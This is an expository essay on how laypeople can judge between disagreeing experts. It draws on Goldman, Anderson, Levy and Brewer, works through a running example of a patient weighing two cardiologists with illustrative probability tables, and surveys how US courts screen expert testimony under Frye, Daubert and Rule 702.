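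Anderson counts what she calls dialogic irrationality against an expert's trustworthiness. This means repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutations. Her example is an opponent of evolution who argues with a palaeontologist about transitional fossils, the remains of species intermediate between older and newer groups. The palaeontologist answers his claim, and the opponent repeats it. Goldman treats such conduct as evidence about competence, but Anderson treats it as evidence of irresponsibility, because she thinks a responsible expert is accountable to everyone else inquiring into the question.

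A layperson applying her criterion may be able to see only that someone has published a reply, not whether the reply refutes the claim. An expert who stops responding may have already answered the same objection many times. The patient should look for an earlier answer, for example in a leaflet from Hall's clinic, before she holds his silence against him.

Avitabile and Demichelis extend the criterion from disputes between experts to conversations between experts and laypeople. They argue that an expert's moves in an argument should not hamper public discussion when public interests are at stake. They illustrate this with simplified versions of two exchanges from the Italian talk show *Piazza Pulita* in April 2021. The scientist Andrea Crisanti was defending Covid-19 lockdowns against the politician Claudio Borghi. Borghi objected that Professor Ioannidis, whom he called the top expert in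 epidemiology, had found that lockdowns brought little or no benefit. Crisanti answered only that the emptiness of the remark spoke for itself.

Borghi also said that Crisanti was an expert on the *Anopheles* mosquito and not on human viruses, a hostile version of Walton's field question. This time Crisanti gave a reason. He said that epidemics of malaria, cholera and influenza share ecological features that do not depend on the agent that transmits them, and that he knew which genetic and environmental factors help a disease to spread. Avitabile and Demichelis think that only this second reply gave viewers a reason to trust him. It suggested that he knew his subject, and it gave other experts and members of the public claims they could contradict.

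Their verdict on the first reply seems right about how Crisanti argued, but it would have been a poor guide to the facts. A week later the programme interviewed Ioannidis, who corrected what Borghi had attributed to him. A viewer who lost confidence in lockdowns because Crisanti dodged the objection would have been relying on an inaccurate objection. The second reply could have won trust it didn't deserve, since a confident person with no knowledge of malaria could have said the same thing, and only specialists can judge whether such knowledge carries over to a respiratory virus.

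### When to press, and what to press for

The patient should ask again when a reply gives no reason or an irrelevant one. Rephrasing the question first is fair, since a busy doctor may have misunderstood it. The patient may find it hard to ask again. Walton describes a halo effect that makes people reluctant to question experts, and he warns that a clever speaker can exploit it by making anyone who raises a doubt look presumptuous.

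She also needs to know when to stop, because she can always ask another question. Walton first held that asking any of his six questions suspends the argument until someone answers it adequately, and that the questioner must then ask another or accept the conclusion. In 2001 his colleague Chris Reed asked whether critical questions could appear as statements in an argument diagram. Walton could not see how, because just asking some questions defeats an argument, while others have no effect without supporting evidence.

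Carneades, a computer system for modelling arguments, assigns the burden of proof according to the question. If someone asks what evidence the expert has, the side relying on the expert must produce some or lose the argument. If someone suggests that the expert is unreliable, or that other experts disagree, they must support the suggestion. The same rule makes sense in the consulting room. Hall should give the patient his reasons as soon as she asks for them, but he need not defend his honesty unless she has some grounds for doubting it. If she says that another expert disagrees, she can support this with Weiss's opinion.

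An answer is more useful to the patient when part of it is exoteric, meaning that she can check it herself. She can get such answers by asking each doctor what she would see if the diagnosis were right but not if it were wrong. Suppose Weiss replies that a monitor worn for a day will record at least a thousand skipped beats, and Hall expects fewer than a hundred. She can read the number in the clinic's report. Or suppose Weiss says that the national guideline recommends tablets for people like her, and Hall says that it covers only people who have had a heart attack. She can look up the guideline and find out which doctor described it correctly, without relying on either of them. This does not settle the diagnosis, since Hall could be right about the guideline and wrong about her heart.

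A check is useful only if the two doctors expect different results. If Hall and Weiss both expect the skipped beats to continue for a week, she will learn nothing about their dispute by waiting that long.

Concessions are harder to interpret. Suppose Hall admits that he had not known about her family's history of heart disease. A strict count of rebuttals would treat this as a failure to answer, just as if he had said nothing. But an adviser who cares only about winning has a motive to avoid such admissions, so the concession is some evidence of honesty, much as an unfavourable report on a drug is more credible when the drug's maker paid for it. Avitabile and Demichelis also count openness to changing one's mind as part of an expert's responsibility to the public. A concession is weaker evidence of honesty if it does little damage to his case, because a skilled advocate may give up a small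 point to look fair.

Hall's next response is often more informative. If family history was one of his reasons for calling the heartbeat harmless, he should now be less sure, or explain why his other reasons are enough. If he stays just as confident without explaining why, family history was probably not what convinced him.

### The prepared advocate

Someone who has prepared thoroughly can pass most of these tests without being right. Levy, citing Guerrero, argues that smooth, superficially convincing rebuttals show familiarity with a subject and rhetorical skill rather than genuine expertise. He accepts that doing worse in a debate can expose people who know little about an issue or argue badly. But the advocates who matter in long public disputes, such as those industry pays to question climate science, do not have these weaknesses. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine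 experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He suspects that such disputes last partly because both sides seem to have good replies. His wider scepticism about Goldman's list rests on similar arguments. The Reuters Institute reports that journalists use performance in debate as one cue to which experts deserve attention, so the problem also affects which experts the public hears.

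Some invented numbers show how serious the objection is. Suppose the patient starts at even odds on whether an adviser is a true expert or a polished impostor. A true expert gives a satisfactory answer to any objection with probability 0.95. The impostor, who has studied the usual objections, manages it with probability 0.90. If the adviser answers five objections, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^5 \approx 1.31$$

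and her confidence that she is dealing with a true expert rises only from 50% to about 57%. Now suppose that she asks for answers she can check, and that this cuts the impostor's rate to 0.50. The ratio becomes

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.50}\right)^5 \approx 24.8$$

and her confidence rises to about 96%. She would need about 60 answers of the first kind to learn as much as she learns from five of the second.

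If prepared debaters do better than experts, as Levy claims, good answers to objections should make a non-expert less confident that the speaker is an expert. If an impostor answers each objection well with probability 0.95 and a true expert with probability 0.90, five good answers should lower her confidence from 50% to about 43%. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, but it could describe a televised debate between a researcher and a professional spokesman.

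Both calculations assume that the answers are independent once we know which kind of adviser is giving them. An impostor who has answered four objections would then be no more likely than before to answer the fifth. In practice, though, someone who has prepared for one objection has usually prepared for the others. Suppose that half of all impostors are well prepared and answer 90% of checkable objections, while the other half answer 10%. The average is still 50%, but about 30% of impostors will now answer all five, instead of about 3%. The table gives the patient's confidence that the adviser is a true expert in each case, both when the adviser answers every objection and when the adviser fails once.

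| How often an impostor answers an objection | All five answered | Four answered, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 38% |
| 50%, each answer independent | 96% | 57% |
| 50% on average, half of impostors well prepared | 72% | 55% |

In the last row, the first few questions expose most of the badly prepared impostors, and each later answer helps as little as in the first row. The patient would learn more from a different kind of question than from more of the same kind. An advocate may not have rehearsed for an objection from a new source or a request to forecast the patient's own test results.

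The table also shows that one failure can outweigh several successes. In the first row, one missed objection halves the odds, and the expert would have to answer 13 more to restore them. This is a good reason to read evasions carefully, as the Ioannidis case suggests, because wrongly deciding that an expert has dodged a question can do more damage than wrongly deciding that he has answered it.

The 96% is only the probability that the adviser is an expert. If experts are right 80% of the time and impostors 50%, the advice had a 65% chance of being right before she asked anything. That chance rises to about 67% after five polished answers and about 79% after five checkable ones.

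Levy's objection therefore seems correct about replies that a layperson can judge only by how they sound. It is weaker against checkable replies, because rehearsing an explanation doesn't help an advocate if the guideline lacks the passage they cite. Checkable replies may be scarce in the disputes Levy has in mind. He says that when track records are easy to understand, people have usually already used them and the dispute has ended. The same is probably true of easily checked objections. But when two local cardiologists disagree, people may not yet have asked the obvious questions.

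### Experts who change sides

Sometimes an expert answers an objection by accepting it and changing his mind. *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* (Bennington, 2020) argues that such a conversion can give an expert's testimony more weight than if he had held the view all along. The change must appear to have been caused by evidence, and the expert must show no sign of bias. When these conditions hold, Bennington thinks a layperson who trusts the expert should sometimes follow him even against the current consensus.

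His example of a conversion that probably deserves extra weight is Richard Muller's. Muller, a physicist, had been sceptical about climate change, but by 2012 he accepted that the climate was warming, that the reported rate was accurate and that humans were the main cause. Muller's agreement counts for more than that of the followers of Goldman's guru, because he had already shown that he would not accept a view merely because the majority held it.

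The likelihood ratio shows how much evidence a conversion might add. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of sceptical experts would change their minds within ten years if the view they reject were true, and 1% would do so if it were false. One conversion then has a ratio of 10, which would take a layperson from even odds to about 91% confidence in the view. A sceptic who doesn't convert has a ratio of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which would barely change her confidence. The 10% figure depends on how open to evidence the sceptics are.

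A layperson rarely meets a convert at random, though. With those figures, about ten in a thousand sceptics would still convert to a false view, and campaigners would make sure the public heard about them. She should ask how many experts have moved in the other direction. An expert who converts has also been wrong at least once, either before or after changing his mind, which counts slightly against his judgement in general.

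Motives are a further difficulty. Bennington discusses the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who has argued that 'Oumuamua, an interstellar object that astronomers spotted in 2017, may be part of an alien spacecraft, though Bennington is unsure whether Loeb ever held a different view. Loeb has risked his reputation and put up with criticism from colleagues, which might suggest that he has strong evidence, but an unusual theory also attracts attention, and a person who wants attention may put up with criticism to get it. A convert's sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity only if the convert has not gained something else in return.

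A doctor's change of mind would help the patient most if she could trace it to a particular reason. If Hall reads the monitor's report, finds the thousand skipped beats that Weiss had predicted and changes his diagnosis, she knows what changed his mind and can check the number in the report. If he changes it after a telephone call with Weiss and cannot say why, he may have deferred to a colleague, and she would still have only one independent opinion.

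## Whether indirect evidence can justify belief

Suppose the patient has compared the two doctors' records, qualifications and interests, relayed their objections to each other, and come to favour Dr. Hall. A sceptic can admit that she was careful and still deny that she has any good reason to think Hall is right. Brewer makes a similar argument about courts in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998). He argues that a non-expert who chooses between scientific experts by their credentials, reputation and demeanour makes an "epistemically arbitrary" choice, roughly one made without good reason to think the chosen expert is correct. Levy has more confidence in the kinds of evidence on Goldman's list, but he thinks laypeople lack the expertise needed to settle a real dispute with them.

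### Brewer's four routes

Brewer begins with Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had tried to prove for about 360 years. He imagines two groups of mathematicians who still disagree about whether Andrew Wiles has proved it after hearing each other's reasons. Someone then suggests that a dozen non-mathematicians listen to both sides and decide. Anyone who cared about the truth would doubt this procedure, because it gives the question to the people least able to answer it. Brewer finds it disturbingly close to what happens when a lay judge or jury has to choose between scientific witnesses.

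His argument has four steps:

1. A person who chooses between disagreeing scientific experts chooses arbitrarily unless she understands the aims and methods of science.
2. Lay judges and jurors lack this understanding, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour instead.
3. Credentials, reputation and demeanour cannot make up for the missing understanding.
4. Lay judges and jurors therefore choose arbitrarily between experts, and the verdicts they base on those choices are often arbitrary too, and so not legally justified.

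The third step needs the most support. Brewer considers four ways a layperson might defer to an expert with good reason. The patient could second-guess the substance by reading the tracing herself, but if she could do that, she would not need a cardiologist. She could apply general canons of reasoning, such as the rule against contradicting oneself. This would catch a careless expert, but Hall and Weiss can each be consistent and still disagree. She could go by demeanour, but a sincere and confident doctor may be mistaken, and coaching can produce the same manner. Or she could go by credentials, which is the most promising route but has three problems.

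**Underdetermination.** Experts who disagree may have equally good credentials, which then give a non-expert no reason to believe one over the other. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) adapts an example from a US Supreme Court case. Bob, a heavy smoker with a family history of lung cancer, worked for 18 years as an electrician around PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. He now has lung cancer and blames the PCBs. Two tenured professors of medicine, nationally known for their work on these chemicals, support him. Dillon then imagines two equally qualified doctors who have read the same studies and reached the opposite conclusion.

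A medical degree is only as reliable as the judgement of the people who award it. If the patient asks another expert whether Hall's medical school is any good, she needs a reason to trust that expert too, which starts a regress.

She could stop the regress by deciding whose credentials count, but that may beg the question by assuming an answer to the dispute. If a cardiologist and a homeopath disagree about her heart, and she counts only cardiologists' qualifications, she has already decided which of the two fields understands hearts.

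### How far Brewer's argument reaches

Underdetermination depends on the case. Brewer says that his doubt applies when the scientific testimony in a case meets an "underdetermination condition". In the German dispute over nitrogen oxides, by contrast, one professor had studied their toxic effects and the other had not. Equal credentials don't favour either doctor (their likelihood ratio is 1), but the patient can still learn something from the doctors' records or from a third opinion.

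A track record can at least partly resolve the regress and question-begging problems. Someone who sees eclipses occur when an astronomer predicted them does not need a second astronomer to vouch for the first, or to assume that astronomy is sound. This also casts doubt on Brewer's first step, because the onlooker has a good reason to trust the astronomer, of the kind Goldman labels R*, even if she understands nothing about the aims and methods of astronomy.

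But visible successes usually support trust in a whole field, not in one specialist over another. The patient may have excellent reasons to prefer cardiology to homeopathy but almost none to prefer Hall to Weiss. Brewer's word "arbitrary" therefore describes the choice between two well-matched specialists much better than it describes lay trust in science generally.

### Levy's argument from inside the criteria

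Levy's argument is harder to answer because he agrees that Goldman's criteria separate reliable experts from unreliable ones, and that people use them, often successfully. But Goldman also wanted the criteria to support the judgement that one layperson is trusting well and another badly. Levy thinks they fail at this in long-running disputes, where the dissenting side has an answer ready for each criterion.

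| Evidence | What a dissenter may answer | What a layperson would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Most experts agree | They are following the herd | How far experts in this field should rely on one another |
| Journals and citations favour one side | Editors and colleagues shut dissenters out | Whether the dissenters' work deserved more attention |
| One side has better credentials | Eminent scientists support us too | Whose eminence bears on this question |
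| One side has a financial interest | Grants and prestige influence the other side | How much each pressure distorts the results |
| One side has a better record | Its successes are false or irrelevant | How to interpret the disputed data |

Agreement among experts best shows the difficulty of relying on indirect evidence. As Goldman said, agreement counts only to the extent that the experts are independent, but scientists have to depend on one another. Hardwig's example is a physics article whose 99 authors relied on each other's work. Similarly, a biologist may rely on the theory of evolution without being an expert on it. The layperson therefore has to judge whether scientists defer to one another too much. Levy thinks this takes inside knowledge, because the right amount of deference among glaciologists may be wrong among computational linguists.

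Outsiders sometimes misjudge whether experts are behaving properly. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) discusses the emails made public from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit. Many readers thought they showed scientists suppressing data and rival papers, but the scientists were mostly doing what their field considered normal and respectable.

Track records can be just as hard to assess. Assessing the experts who recommended Covid-19 lockdowns would require weighing the deaths the lockdowns prevented against the harm from isolation and lost economic activity. Levy points out that researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected deaths. One estimate links it to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. But there is also evidence that total mortality tends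 to fall during recessions. A layperson cannot use track records to choose between experts who disagree about what the outcomes were.

Levy also attacks the common defence of the scientific mainstream that anyone who disproved human-caused climate change would become famous. Disproving it would take years of work and the cooperation of many laboratories, so the pressures that dissenters complain about could prevent anyone from doing it. Anderson's reply to the charge of suppression has the same weakness. She expected dissenters to publish their unfairly rejected papers, but they could not publish research that nobody had funded. Levy does not believe that climate scientists are as compromised as the lobbyists who attack them. He claims only that a layperson who seriously wonders whether they are cannot settle the question with arguments like these.

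Grundmann raises a similar objection to identifying experts by their ability to teach. Laypeople can see whether a pupil has learned to apply a doctrine and pass it on, but people have successfully taught astrology, phrenology and alchemy. A better test would be whether the pupil has gained real knowledge, but laypeople usually cannot apply it. He makes the same objection to identifying experts by their skill in argument.

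### The comparison with epistemic trespassing

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field settles a question in another by assessing the evidence himself instead of relying on that field's experts. A specialist in the evolution of viruses would be trespassing if he decided, on his own assessment of the evidence, that lockdowns did more good than harm. Trespassers are usually far less reliable than the field's own experts, and may not know enough to notice. Following the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, Levy treats trespassing as a defeater. A defeater is information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have, like the sight of the blindfold in Goldman's example of the parked car.

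Levy then argues that if trained scientists are unreliable outside their own fields, laypeople must be at least as unreliable there. In his view, a layperson who picks a side in a persistent dispute between experts is settling a question in their field, because she has to judge the experts' independence, their incentives and the relevance of their records. Once she realises this, she has a defeater for her own choice.

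Even spotting a trespasser, an expert who makes claims outside their field, can take expertise. The philosopher Johnny Brennan classes William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change, as a trespasser. But climate science needs physicists, so Happer's profession alone does not show that he is outside his field.

The comparison seems weaker for simple facts about people. A patient who learns that Weiss is paid for every prescription can see, without knowing any cardiology, that this counts somewhat against Weiss's advice. Levy is right that the patient can't say how much it counts, but a person can know that evidence counts against a claim without knowing how strongly.

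Levy also moves too quickly from "far less reliable than an expert" to a defeater, because a judgement can be much worse than an expert's and still be better than chance. He acknowledges that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out, since the layperson can build on whatever both sides accept. He also makes an exception for trespassers when a whole field has a bad track record, which outsiders can sometimes see for themselves.

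Some invented figures show how much weak judgement would help. Suppose two advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, their mistakes are independent, and the patient uses indirect evidence to guess which of them is generally more reliable. The table gives the probability that the adviser she picks is right in this case.

| How often she picks the more reliable adviser | Two cardiologists, right 80% and 70% of the time | An expert right 80% of the time and an impostor right 50% |
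|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 74% |
| 75% | 57% | 65% |
| 60% | 53% | 56% |
| 40% | 47% | 44% |

In the first three rows she may reasonably favour the adviser she picked, although none of the figures is high enough for her to treat the matter as settled. She gains much less when both advisers are competent. In the last row she would do better to toss a coin, but she may feel just as careful and confident as she would in the first.

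### Extending trust that one already has

Levy explains the last row by saying that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have, so the criteria cannot be the basis for that trust. People will trust the experts employed or quoted by institutions they already trust, whether those are the main universities and newspapers or others. Levy compares viewers of Fox News with readers of the *New York Times*. People in both groups usually don't check an expert's record. They rely on a short introduction that gives the expert's job, and reasonably leave the checking to a source they trust.

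Advice to look at credentials will therefore seldom help people who trust the wrong sources. Campaigners against Covid-19 vaccines already advertise the credentials of Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Kahan's experiment, in which people rated the same credentials differently depending on the expert's conclusion, also fits Levy's account.

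Grundmann's advice to start by trusting the scientific community can be read as an attempt to give everyone a good starting point. He thinks laypeople probably know roughly how the community chooses its members, and may keep trusting it until they discover, perhaps through journalists, that it has broken its own standards.

This gives a layperson an answer to Levy's dissenter. People can accuse scientists of groupthink without having discovered any, so she can believe a scientist without first refuting every accusation. But someone who follows different journalists may sincerely think that groupthink has been discovered, and under Grundmann's rule he should then stop trusting scientists.

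Levy's claim still seems too strong if it means that the criteria can never help someone who judges badly whom to trust, because few people judge badly on every subject. A man may reject vaccines because he thinks drug companies have indoctrinated all doctors, and still take the antibiotics his doctor prescribes. His reason for refusing vaccines applies equally to the antibiotics, so he has to accept the vaccines, refuse the antibiotics, or find a better reason for treating them differently. If he trusts his doctor about infections, he can also trust what she tells him about vaccines.

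Watson similarly suggests that non-experts form trusting relationships with experts in neighbouring fields and use their advice to adjust how much they trust other experts. The patient could ask the family doctor who has treated her for years what he thinks of the two cardiologists. Watson says that someone without such an adviser may have to suspend judgement.

### Reliable trust that one cannot defend

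Another reply to the sceptics is that the patient may not need to show that her trust is well placed. Levy classes both Goldman and Hardwig as externalists, who hold that a person can know something without having access to what justifies her belief. Under reliabilism, one version of this view, a belief is justified if it came from a reliable method, even if the believer cannot show that the method is reliable. So if the patient believes a good cardiologist, she may know that her heart is healthy even though she could not answer Brewer or Levy.

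This justifies much ordinary trust, but it is less helpful when two experts disagree. Suppose Hall and Weiss are each right 80% of the time. When they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so a patient who picks between them at random will be right only half the time in these cases, even though each doctor is right 80% of the time overall. Believing a cardiologist is a reliable method, but when two cardiologists disagree, the patient also needs a reliable way to choose between them. Under externalism, she must have such a way but doesn't have to prove that she has it.

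The reply works for someone who has learned to trust good institutions. Two sisters might be brought up differently, one to follow the national academies of science and the other to follow a popular healer. Both extend their trust carefully to new experts. A reliabilist can say that only the first sister's beliefs are justified, though neither sister could discover this by examining her own reasoning. The first sister was lucky in her upbringing, but her beliefs are not lucky guesses, because the same habit would lead her to the right answer on many other questions. Reliabilism does not help the second sister, because she does not know that she is the one who should change.

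### Leefmann and Lesle's performative account

Leefmann and Lesle, in *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony without Epistemic Trust*, agree that asking an expert is usually a reliable way to acquire true beliefs, but they want the layperson to have reasons of her own. Someone who asks an astrophysicist whether Pluto is a planet, and accepts the answer "no" without asking anything further, has a true belief but cannot answer anyone who doubts it.

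They also don't think Goldman's methods are enough. They argue that a layperson who spent most of her effort checking experts might as well have become one. This is usually an exaggeration, since asking ten friends about a mechanic takes much less time than learning to repair cars.

In their account, an expert gives a layperson justification by answering his doubts. In their example, a man feels well, but after a routine check-up his doctor tells him he has a serious disease. When he asks why she thinks so, she says there is no other plausible explanation for his blood test figures, and this satisfies him. He now has a reason to accept her as an expert, and therefore to believe the diagnosis, although he has not acquired her medical reasons and need not understand the figures. If a new doubt comes up, perhaps because friends tell him the same figures point to a different disease, he may lose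 his justification until she answers that too.

Whether an answer is good enough depends on the people to whom a layperson will have to defend his belief. Leefmann and Lesle accept a surprising consequence. If a doctor says only that she is the expert and knows better, and her patient is satisfied, he is justified among people who would accept that answer, though he would struggle to defend his belief to anyone more sceptical. Experts are more justified than laypeople because they can answer more doubts from more kinds of people.

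One objection is that a skilled liar can answer doubts too. Leefmann and Lesle reply that the deception will be exposed when the victim goes home. His friends will raise the same doubts, and he will be unable to answer them because he lacks the liar's rhetorical talent. Leefmann and Lesle also expect a false claim to keep producing new doubts. They admit that a liar with access to the mass media might convince the whole community and escape detection.

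This reply does not fit well with another part of their account. They say that a layperson can be justified even if he cannot repeat the expert's reasons to others, but their defence against the liar depends on the layperson being unable to repeat the liar's reasons. A patient with a poor memory may be just as unable to repeat an honest doctor's reasons. A false reason can also be very easy to repeat. A patient could easily tell his family that nine out of ten patients got better after taking the tablets, even if nine out of ten would have got better without them.

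The account also gives the woman with two cardiologists no way to choose if both keep answering her. Weiss's explanation raises a doubt about Hall's diagnosis, Hall answers it, and Weiss answers Hall. The woman could end up able to defend either diagnosis well to her friends, which would help her explain her decision but has little to do with which doctor is right.

### What the sceptics defeat

The sceptics are most convincing when they argue against outright belief on a question that comparable experts still dispute. In Watson's example, the committee that advises the UK on vaccination did not recommend a Covid-19 vaccine for children aged 12 to 15, citing considerable uncertainty about its safety, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did recommend it. Watson thinks everyone, including other experts, should have suspended judgement about whether the vaccine was safe for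 that age group. The UK government then authorised it, but this did not settle the disagreement about safety, because the government also considered the harm that isolation did to children's schooling and mental health.

Levy's skeptical argument does not extend to a broad and long-standing consensus, so it does not undermine most lay knowledge of science. He argues that nobody could ever rely on a consensus if people first had to show that it formed properly. He accepts that laypeople can come to know things from experts, and Watson goes further, holding that people who have seen the evidence of an expert's authority would be irresponsible not to trust the expert.

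A layperson can also still have some reason to prefer one expert to another. A parent who suspended judgement about the vaccine still had to decide whether her child would have it, and she could reasonably give some weight to any evidence that favoured one of the two bodies. Watson denies that credentials, records and similar signs are enough to tell experts from charlatans, or to settle conclusively who has authority, but weak evidence can favour one side without doing either. The layperson's choice is arbitrary in Brewer's sense only when all the evidence is evenly balanced or she has no idea which side it favours.

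A layperson usually cannot prove to a determined opponent that she has trusted the right expert, because each of them will offer evidence that depends on sources the other rejects. Goldman's hope of showing who trusts well and who trusts badly therefore mostly fails here, except where both people can look at the same result. But the layperson can still have good reason for her trust. The patient can be right to favour Hall even if she could never convince one of Weiss's loyal patients.

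### Changing the conditions of trust

Levy concludes that philosophers can give individual laypeople little useful advice. He says that "trust well" is correct but may not help anyone much. He would rather improve the conditions in which people decide whom to trust, and he takes commerce as his model. As societies grew larger and more anonymous, buyers could no longer count on knowing a seller's reputation, and lenders might know nothing about a borrower. Governments responded with regulation, and traders formed associations and stock exchanges.

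Levy wants similar arrangements for information, so that the signs people already go by match reliability more closely. The more reliable news sources would reach more people, real experts would be easier to tell from charlatans, and widely trusted institutions would endorse well-tested claims. Anderson also wants social reforms, but she thinks her criteria already work and that political division keeps people from using them, so she would encourage discussion across party lines. Levy would change the signs themselves, which would also help people who check very little.

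Dillon proposes something similar for the US federal courts. He accepts that only people with expertise in the relevant science can judge scientific evidence competently. Since no judge or juror can master every science, he would create an office of scientific experts within the judiciary, with authority to decide scientific questions before trial. The court as an institution would then have the expertise that individual judges and jurors lack.

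Levy admits that such reforms could give governments or companies too much power. Whoever decides which news sources are reliable may have interests of their own. Endorsements can also backfire. Watson cites a finding that British consumers estimated the safety of a genetically modified food more or less reasonably, but that their confidence fell sharply when they heard that the government was satisfied with it. In the United States, conservatives were more likely than moderates or liberals to express great confidence in science in the early 1970s, but the least likely by 2010. An institution that many people distrust cannot make a claim more credible by endorsing it. New arrangements would probably need to earn the public's trust first, for example by publishing forecasts that people can check.

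## How courts let lay juries judge opposing experts

Dillon would have an office of experts decide scientific questions in the US federal courts. At present lay jurors often decide them, after listening to experts whom the two sides have hired. Suppose the patient follows Dr. Hall's advice, takes no tablets and has a stroke a year later. She sues him for negligence, and the jury has to decide whether her heartbeat was dangerous when he saw it. Dr. Weiss testifies for her and Dr. Lind testifies for Hall. The case goes through five stages:

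1. The judge decides whether the jury may hear each expert.
2. Weiss gives direct testimony, answering questions from the patient's lawyer.
3. Hall's lawyer cross-examines Weiss.
4. Lind testifies for the other side and faces cross-examination too.
5. The jury deliberates and reaches a verdict.

*Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence* (Godden and Walton, 2006) cites a account by Learned Hand, later a federal judge, of how courts have used experts. Early courts either chose jurors with experience of the subject or called in skilled advisers, whose opinions the court could adopt or ignore. Expert witnesses appeared in the early seventeenth century. In 1901 Hand objected, much as Brewer did later, that jurors are not competent to choose between expert witnesses.

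### Screening by the judge

Ordinary witnesses normally report what they saw or heard, but experts may also say what they infer from the evidence. Saks (2023), in *Expert Evidence*, explains that courts worry about this freedom because a lawyer who dislikes one expert's opinion can often find another expert, whereas only a few people may have seen an accident. In an experiment he cites, researchers randomly assigned each of 108 experts to one side and paid them to review the same case files. The experts' opinions leaned towards their assigned side without any prompting.

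Sincere experts can also mislead a court. Fire investigators relied for decades on nearly two dozen supposed signs of arson, until tests showed that they could not use them to tell deliberate fires from accidental ones. Saks thinks the danger is worse when one side has easier access to experts in a field, because jurors who hear no disagreement may assume there are no grounds for it.

Nineteenth-century American courts often accepted people as experts if they had succeeded in a relevant trade. The court could not apply this standard in *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the defence offered an expert who used an early lie detector based on blood pressure. Nobody was yet selling such tests, so the court relied on the judgment of scientists rather than customers. It held that a new scientific principle must have "gained general acceptance" in its field, and excluded the evidence.

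The main attraction of the Frye test is that a judge can apply it without understanding the science. But a sound new method may fail the test, and an unsound one may pass if the judge asks only the people who sell it. Saks gives the example of voiceprints, which supposedly identify a speaker from a recording. Courts always admitted the evidence when they asked only voiceprint examiners, and always excluded it when they also consulted acoustical engineers, linguists and statisticians.

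The Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Their experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and new analyses of old data, which the lower courts rejected as not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, adopted in 1975, did not contain the Frye test. Judges must instead decide whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the case. The Court suggested four factors:

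- **Testing:** whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has.
- **Peer review:** whether other scientists have examined the work, usually before publication.
- **Error rate:** how often the technique gives a wrong result, and whether standards govern its use.
- **General acceptance:** whether scientists in the field accept it.

No single factor is decisive. Suppose Weiss claims that one feature of the tracing predicts strokes. The judge might ask whether researchers have followed patients with that feature, whether they published the results, how many of those patients stayed healthy, and whether other cardiologists use the feature. Godden and Walton argue that such criteria are best seen as critical questions, like those the patient put to Hall. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who are not scientists, such as engineers.

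Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now governs this screening. Since its amendment in December 2023, the side offering a qualified expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

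The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, explains that many courts had treated the requirements as questions of weight for the jury. If Weiss had studied too few patients, those courts might have let the jury decide how much that mattered. The judge must now, under the amended text, first find that the data are sufficient. The last requirement also lets a judge stop an expert who uses a sound method from claiming more than it can show.

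### Lay judges screening for lay jurors

Most judges have no scientific training either. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented from part of *Daubert*, feared the decision would turn judges into amateur scientists. He admitted he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", which roughly means that some possible result would prove the theory wrong.

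Gatowski and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state trial judges. Most supported their role in screening expert evidence, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and only 4% error rates. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit a psychological study described to them. The descriptions varied in whether the study had a serious flaw and whether it had passed peer review, but neither made much difference to the judges' decisions. Brewer's objection to lay deference therefore applies to judges as well as juries.

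A judge gets some help from both sides, who can submit written arguments and question the experts at a hearing before trial. Earlier rulings are a less reliable guide. In 1999 the Kentucky Supreme Court allowed experts to compare hairs under a microscope because five earlier Kentucky cases had supposedly found the technique generally accepted. Saks reports that none of the five had analysed the question. He also cites an FBI study that found exaggerated conclusions in more than 98% of reports and testimony by the government's hair examiners.

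Poor screening by judges may be worse than none. In *The Gatekeeper Effect*, Schweitzer and Saks (2009) found that people thought the same expert evidence more persuasive when it appeared in a trial than outside court, apparently because they assumed a judge had checked it. If half the studies lawyers offer are flawed, and a judge admits 60% of the sound ones and 60% of the flawed ones, half of the studies the jury hears about will still be flawed, but jurors may trust them more than if no judge had screened them.

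### What jurors notice under cross-examination

In direct testimony, Weiss can give a prepared explanation to a friendly lawyer. Hall's lawyer can then cross-examine Weiss about fees, inconsistencies and weaknesses in the research. The lawyer is usually a layperson too, but can prepare the questions with Lind. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence".

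Without help, jurors notice some flaws in an expert's research but miss others. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a written account of a child sexual abuse trial, in which a defence expert described his own study of witnesses' memory and suggestibility. The researchers prepared four versions of the expert's study. One was sound. Another had no control group, so it could not show what would have happened without the treatment. A third had a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. In the fourth, the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the result.

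Participants rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not above the other two flawed versions. Even the missing control group did not change how credible they found the child or how well they thought the police had conducted the interview. Jurors can therefore notice a flaw in an expert's research without using it when they decide the facts of the case.

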